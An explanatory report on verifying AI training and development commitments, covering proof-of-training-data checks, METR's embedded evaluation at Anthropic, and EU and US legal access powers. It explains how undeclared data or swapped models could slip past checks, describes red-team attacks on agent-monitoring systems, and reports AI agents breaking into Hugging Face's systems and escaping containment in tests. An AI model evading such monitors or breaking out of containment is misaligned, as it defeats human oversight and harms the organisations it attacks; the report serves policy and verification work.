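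Adding a small amount of data could be enough to defeat the promise. The models in *Deep Ignorance* learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Maiwald and colleagues, further training on at most 305 million tokens of the missing material restored the lost ability. That is about one part in 1,800 of the original data, and the computing would cost less than $100. They estimate that recovery would cost about $80 for even the largest of their own protein models.

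A model can also be dangerous even if the developer has fully kept the promise. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question or a search tool found it. The inspector would therefore also have to check the deployed system's tools if the government cares about what the model can do and not only what it learned.

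### Proof of training data

The hardest part of this inspection is showing that the declared data really produced the weights. Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper method, which they call proof of training data:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a single number. This number determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one item would change both completely, which makes it extremely hard to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights.
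2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The stretch between two checkpoints is called a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the checker the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The checker recalculates the number and confirms the starting weights and the order.
4. The checker tests each checkpoint on about 1 percent of the data from the segment before it. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen and then gradually forget them, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memory of its own segment.
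5. The checker measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
6. The checker repeats the training in suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Small rounding differences are normal.

The new tests use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the training run, and repeating segments takes additional computing. Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, by posing as a dishonest developer. They joined two separate runs, invented checkpoints between real ones, and skipped data they claimed to have used. The memory tests exposed all of these tricks.

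A developer that broke the promise about viruses would more likely do the opposite and train on extra data without declaring it. The memory tests can't detect this, because the checker doesn't have the extra data to test. Repeating the right segment does reveal it, even if the extra data amount to only 5 percent of the segment and come from a different source. But the checker has to choose that segment. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the checker repeats 30 at random:

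- If the developer added data to 100 segments, the chance of choosing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent.
- If the developer added data to only one segment, the chance is 3 percent.

Adding a lot of data to one segment would move the weights unusually far and attract attention. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adding a modest amount to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect hidden backdoors, which need very little data.

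The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can specify the data in advance. The checker needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and has to see the developer's data, code and weights. A company might show these to a trusted auditor, but a state would be much less likely to show them to a rival. Shavit suggests giving the checker only hashes and running the tests on a sealed cluster.

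### Catching small additions

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to catching undeclared data. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and repeats a random 1 percent of the updates. In tests, it almost always caught undeclared additions that were big enough to corrupt a model, which the memory tests did not catch reliably. It made training at most 19 percent slower for a model with 2 billion weights.

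Those additions were spread evenly through the run. If undeclared data affect 300 updates, repeating 1 percent of all updates has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If the data affect only ten updates, the chance is about 10 percent.

With full access to the training records, a checker can also check whether a text was in the data. This works for a list of known dangerous documents, but a reworded copy would have a different hash and go undetected. The system relies on a program on the developer's machines, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter. They designed the system to make published research more trustworthy, and a state would have far more resources for breaking it.

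Exact replay, which already works for inference, can also remove the doubt about rounding in training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) achieved it for a small language model in *OPEN-1B*. They forced every chip to add numbers in the same order, and published the data, the code and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last digit.

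Training ran about five times slower than normal, or nearly seven times slower with the hashes. At five times slower, the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example would take 500 days instead of 100 on 29,000 chips. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown that hashing adds, but most of the total slowdown would remain.

Storing the checkpoints is also a burden. Under *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps the randomly drawn segments for the checker and deletes the rest. The hash prevents the developer from rewriting those segments later. Cryptographic proofs might one day replace some of this work, but what they prove can be narrow. The certificate in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers a model's score on text that the auditor chooses, and the paper warns against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety or origin.

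### Changing code, swapped models and too few reviewers

Software companies change their code constantly, and no inspector could read all of it. To check a training run, however, an inspector needs only the version the developer used, and a hash recorded at the start reveals any later alteration. Liu and Sharma's system further reduces the code to be checked by extracting the compact program that performs each training update, which the checker can rerun without reading the surrounding code. The code around a deployed model is harder to inspect because it keeps changing after the inspection. Inspectors could approve one version and then read only the changes, but the developer would have to report every change, including urgent repairs.

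A developer could show inspectors one model and run another. To detect this, an inspector can record a hash of the approved weights, instructions and filters, and later compare it with a hash of what is running. But if the developer's own computers calculate the second hash, they could repeat the approved one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a security feature of some AI chips that can confirm which code and weights the chip has loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, gives limited protection against skilled physical attacks and is usually impractical for the largest models. Checkers could instead recompute a random sample of the deployed model's answers with the approved weights.

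Baker and colleagues would also require any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. This would stop a developer from passing inspection with a filtered model and then secretly fine-tuning it on virus data, provided checkers can tell which model is running.

Training data often contain personal details and copyrighted works, so giving an inspector a full copy could be unlawful. But Casper and colleagues point out that auditors might need to see the data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted works legally, and that earlier audits found child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

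To limit disclosure, inspectors could run their filter on the developer's machines and receive only the totals and a few flagged documents. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took 80 chips about a day and a half, or 120 chip-days. A dataset 30 times as large would take about 3,600 chip-days, roughly 0.1 percent of the 2.9 million in the example training run. Choi and colleagues also suggest arranging the hashes so that the developer can reveal selected documents and prove that they belong to the declared set without revealing the others.

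The shortage of qualified reviewers may be harder to fix. Outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how a model is made, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only three outside researchers investigated, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Longer stays, such as that of the evaluation organisation METR at Anthropic, give reviewers more time but occupy scarce experts for longer.

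AI could do much of the reading. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A model with that ability could probably also search a developer's code for a disabled filter. Relying on AI to declare a model safe would be riskier. The agent in *AuditBench* failed in 42 percent of attempts even with its best tool, and that tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models that were best at concealment. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so agents using newer models may do better.

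Both sides would also have to trust the AI reviewer, which Scher and Thiergart think depends on favourable developments in the technology. Until then, each side could run its own reviewer on the same material and have human experts examine whatever either reviewer flags.

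## What happened when evaluators worked inside an AI company?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that they would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

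Amodei wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic made the commitment alone, but Amodei asked governments to require the same of other leading developers.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had begun that work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About nine of the project's eleven weeks came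 before the October announcement. So far, the case shows more about unusually deep access for a single project than about evaluators who stay for years.

### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and then share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

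Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR data on its two main stages of training, the compute used in each area of training, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research. It also shared forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access went further than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked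 from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer.

METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly spent on analysing data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the rules on publication at the top. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

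METR had worked under weaker terms shortly before, when it evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published on 1 September (METR, 2026). METR wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. Some editing was to be expected because the summary was for Anthropic's own report on the model, but a reader of an edited text can't tell what the company changed. Under the November terms, a reader at least knows that something is missing and whether it matters.

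### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment until 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks in total. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

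Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report. At that rate, Anthropic's scores rise as much in 12 months as they used to in about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

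The interval covers only the possible error in each model's score, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The scores are decent evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it doubled its speed.

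Access to unreleased models affected the assessment of AI progress. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump hard to defend. METR also learned when Anthropic had made models available to most of its employees, so it could place a model that was never publicly released on the same timeline as the others.

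METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the rate of progress has doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

The interviews helped METR interpret numbers that were easy to misread. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it to credit to AI.

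### The missing evidence

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks.

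Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers and to protect commercial secrets. Withholding information that could speed up others fits Amodei's wish to slow the industry down, but it also fits Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind any particular redaction.

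METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its answers to difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that scientists should see enough evidence to form their own view, because otherwise they can't distinguish a competent evaluator from a careless or overly friendly one.

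Accepting the November report's conclusion requires the second kind of trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about the conclusion. Another group with the same documents might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5.

Redactions would do less harm if the question were narrower. When sealed computers in a data centre recompute a declared job, for example, reporting only the verdict may be enough because the test is exact. There is no exact test for how much AI is speeding up a company, so an evaluator who reports only the answer is offering an expert opinion.

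Cotra also doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet, because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would therefore rather have outsiders investigate and publish evidence than certify compliance. The METR assessment was largely this kind of investigation.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have been closer to verification. Dean and Larsen want every AI company to publish roughly this breakdown. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR made the cancellation public. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but an evaluator can't use a check to catch a company breaking a promise if the company can cancel the check while it is under way.

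### Two accounts of the same acceleration

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

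METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version suggested a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was hardly a lie. But it made an uncertain figure very close to two sound clearly below two, and only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed. Anthropic had the right to redact private information but let METR publish the comparison, which counts in the company's favour.

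The difference also affected how outsiders might judge Anthropic's own safety rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further after reading the November assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Embedded evaluators can publicly dispute the company's reading of its own rules, but nothing in the published terms lets them overrule it.

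### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges mainly objected to the comparison with bank supervisors. A supervisor works for the government and can have bankers prosecuted, and a bank can't opt out of supervision, whereas METR works for itself and Anthropic can ask it to leave. Amodei's comparison is right about where the evaluators work, but not about whom they answer to or what they can compel.

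Gyges also doubts that METR is as independent as an accountant has to be. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that the free use of Anthropic's models is worth a great deal of money, even if METR refuses cash. Gyges traces some of METR's funding, through a chain of grants, to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that nobody can prove the money was meant to reach METR.

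Statements from METR and Anthropic address some of these points. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could do without any one company's goodwill. Other developers have given it free access too. During the assessment, one team member discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but the job offer also shows how small the field is, since the people best qualified to inspect an AI company are often people it would like to hire.

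The best evidence of METR's independence is its published work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. It objected to a staff survey with too few respondents, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence.

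The November assessment tested METR's independence less than its timing suggests. METR published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up just as the company prepared to sell its shares to the public, but Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration since September, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A harder test would come if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise and Anthropic wanted to keep the finding quiet.

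Whether Gyges's objection about staffing holds depends on what the evaluators are supposed to do. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two or three people were enough to produce a useful estimate of one quantity, but to monitor everyday compliance, the six embedded employees would each have to cover hundreds of Anthropic's staff. They could examine a random sample of decisions and documents, but Anthropic can keep items out of the sample by declining requests.

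The remaining objection, that companies can revoke access, may be the most serious for verification because it affects even entirely honest evaluators. Gyges considers it the least serious. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises the redactions. An evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its wording, and readers can't tell whether it did.

METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it can't fill. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR therefore didn't oversell itself, but its statement also supports Gyges's complaint about the banking comparison.

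A contract could fix some of this by giving evaluators access for a set period and the right to publish a list of refused requests. A law could make the access compulsory. More evaluators would also help. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which it names as another evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. If two of these groups separately read the same unredacted evidence, the public could compare their conclusions without seeing the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

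### The White House Accord and other companies

In late September 2026, between Amodei's essay and the October announcement, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and five other AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined Anthropic at the White House meeting. The accord is voluntary and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, has four layers of oversight, which include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards.

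Anthropic describes the framework's provision on outsiders as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy that wording by hosting six people in its offices for a year, or by having a consultant test a finished model for a week. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions for the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The White House has been considering giving the framework legal force.

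There is little sign yet that the pledge has changed what the other companies do. METR says it had already carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic. In October 2026 it published the results of another project at OpenAI, but these concerned systems as they stood on or before 21 July, two months before the accord.

In that project, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR hasn't confirmed this. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, also successfully.

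These exercises were much smaller than the November assessment, but their results are easier to trust because the company can repeat an attack on its monitoring system and see whether it works. If a developer promised to monitor its agents, an embedded evaluator could test that promise far more conclusively than they could test a claim about the speed of research. The evaluator would also have to come back after the developer fixed any flaws, which is a good argument for a permanent presence.

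### From a willing company to an unwilling state

Anthropic invited METR to work inside the company while its chief executive was campaigning for more oversight, but the company still withheld most of the best evidence from the public and cancelled one of the checks. Presumably a less willing company would allow less access, and a state with something to hide would allow even less.

METR also worked from records that Anthropic supplied, so its conclusions depend on those records being genuine. For a company like Anthropic this is a fairly safe assumption, since many employees would have to take part in a deception or keep quiet about it. But a government can threaten people who talk. It could also show evaluators a real laboratory with accurate records while another team, unknown to the laboratory's staff, did the forbidden work elsewhere. Evaluators would learn little about that work from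 interviews and internal documents.

Physical checks can partly make up for this. Counting chips and recomputing samples of work would help to show whether the records match what the machines did. Embedded evaluators could then explain what the work was for, which can't be learned from the machines. In an agreement between rivals, neither method would be much use alone, because false records would mislead the evaluators, and inspectors with accurate measurements might not know which ones mattered.

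Secrecy would also be harder to manage. Anthropic kept its evidence from the public so that competitors wouldn't learn from it, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the government that wants the proof is the competitor. A neutral organisation could examine the evidence and report only its conclusions, much as METR does for the public. Each government would then have to trust its security to the judgement of outsiders whose evidence it couldn't see. An estimate somewhere between 1.3 and 3 is acceptable to readers of METR's report, but a government deciding whether its rival has broken a treaty would probably want something firmer.

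The evaluators would become targets for spies, too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an organisation that held the secrets of two rival states would face much more determined attackers.

States have one advantage over METR, because they can make access mutual, as the INF Treaty did at Votkinsk and in Utah. If either government had expelled the other's inspectors, it would have risked losing access to the other's site. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would mainly lose some public trust.

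## Who can legally demand access today?

METR worked inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to demand the code and weights of AI models on the EU market under certain conditions, and to fine companies that refuse. American laws mostly require AI companies to publish and report information, and they give outsiders no comparable right to examine a model.

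### Documents first, then the model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that offer AI in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. It has special rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under the current text of *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can ask a company for the technical documents the Act requires the company to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. It must state what it wants, why, and by when.

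Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other programs send it questions, or through other technical means, including source code.

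According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach. On paper, this is a stronger position than METR had at Anthropic, which could decline individual requests.

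The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logs that would record the evaluators' work. This makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions.

An inspector checking the earlier example's promise to keep virus data out of a model's training would also want to see the training data. The regulation doesn't name training data, but its list is open-ended, and the Commission could also request the data under Article 91.

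The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. METR, which has worked with most of the large American developers, would have to explain those ties, but the regulation wouldn't automatically exclude it.

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

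The Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. A company that earns its money from its newest model may fear this more than a fine.

### Entering buildings

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to add a power to inspect premises. Under the new *Article 75a*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, AI Office officials can enter a company's buildings, examine and copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities have to help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary.

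This power covers only premises inside the EU, and most of the leading developers do their main work in the United States. Officials could search a company's office in Dublin, but for a data centre in Texas they would have to rely on remote access and the threat of fines.

The power also concerns finished AI systems rather than the models underneath them. *Article 75* makes the AI Office responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials may use what they find only to enforce the AI Act, so they couldn't share it to verify a treaty with China.

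National authorities have separate powers over "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the developer's training and testing data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have failed to settle the matter. But the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

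| Legal power | Who can use it | What they can demand | When | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | To assess compliance | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or its appointed experts | The model, including code and weights | Documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
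| AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office | Entry to premises in the EU, records, explanations from staff | To supervise the AI systems in its charge | Fines; help from the police |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | To check high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Set mainly by national law |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission | Entry to premises, explanations of algorithms, databases | To supervise very large platforms and search engines | Up to 1% of turnover |

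### What the Commission has done with these powers

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. However, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, only three weeks after enforcement began.

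On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says one set of letters asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while another required a smaller group of leading developers to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked this smaller group what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

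In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, including Hugging Face's. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission confirmed the requests in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

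The Commission has announced using its powers only to request information. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or an inspection of a developer's premises, so nobody yet knows how a company would respond to a demand for its weights.

The case may also show whether the Act applies to models that are still under development. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the July tests. It doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but neither company meant its test to reach the real world. But the European Commission already requires developers to tell it about their most advanced models while they are still building them, so some of their duties begin before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over a training run while it is under way, which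 is when a cap or a pause on training would need checking.

The AI Office may also have too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A team of that size can read answers from 30 companies, but it would need outside experts to examine several large models at once. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office has no authority over it.

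### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

The EU has had similar powers over social media for longer. Its Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 69 lets the Commission enter their premises, copy records and require explanations of their algorithms. Article 72 lets it order access to their databases and algorithms and require them to preserve documents. The AI Act's new inspection powers closely follow this model.

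The Commission used some of these powers against the social network X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the algorithm that chooses which posts people see, ordered X to preserve documents about any changes to it for the rest of the year, and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces. A year later it ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the network, until the end of 2026.

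An order to preserve documents would be valuable for verifying AI agreements, because many of the checks described earlier depend on logs and checkpoints that a developer could otherwise delete.

The same case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to public data. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example took 100 days, so a developer could complete seven consecutive runs of that length in those two years.

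### What American law opens to outsiders

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it gives neither the state nor independent evaluators a standing right to inspect code, weights or data centres.

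New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws make developers put promises in writing, which someone could later check. For example, if a developer's public framework describes tests that nobody ran, an employee who knows this can tell the authorities.

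Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need to see material that the other two states let companies withhold. How much they learn will depend on whether they can demand records that a company would rather not show.

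At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. A company that knows the government can block its model has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the public couldn't judge how the tests worked.

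Older laws give officials some general powers to demand information. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. State attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate a possible violation. These powers produce written evidence about a particular concern, so they would be a poor substitute for regular technical inspections.

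### Two proposals for stronger access

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

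The bill names training data, which the EU regulation does not, and makes cooperation a condition of release. Its fine would come to at least $365 million over a year, about as much as the EU's 3 percent maximum for a company with a turnover of $12 billion. Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators would have to introduce it again.

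The other proposal comes from a company it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

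Compulsory embedded evaluators would address one of the main objections to METR's role, that a company can send its evaluators away. Under the speed limits, those evaluators could check compliance with a waiting period that has definite start and end dates. But they would need access to the company's internal systems to see whether staff were already using the new model.

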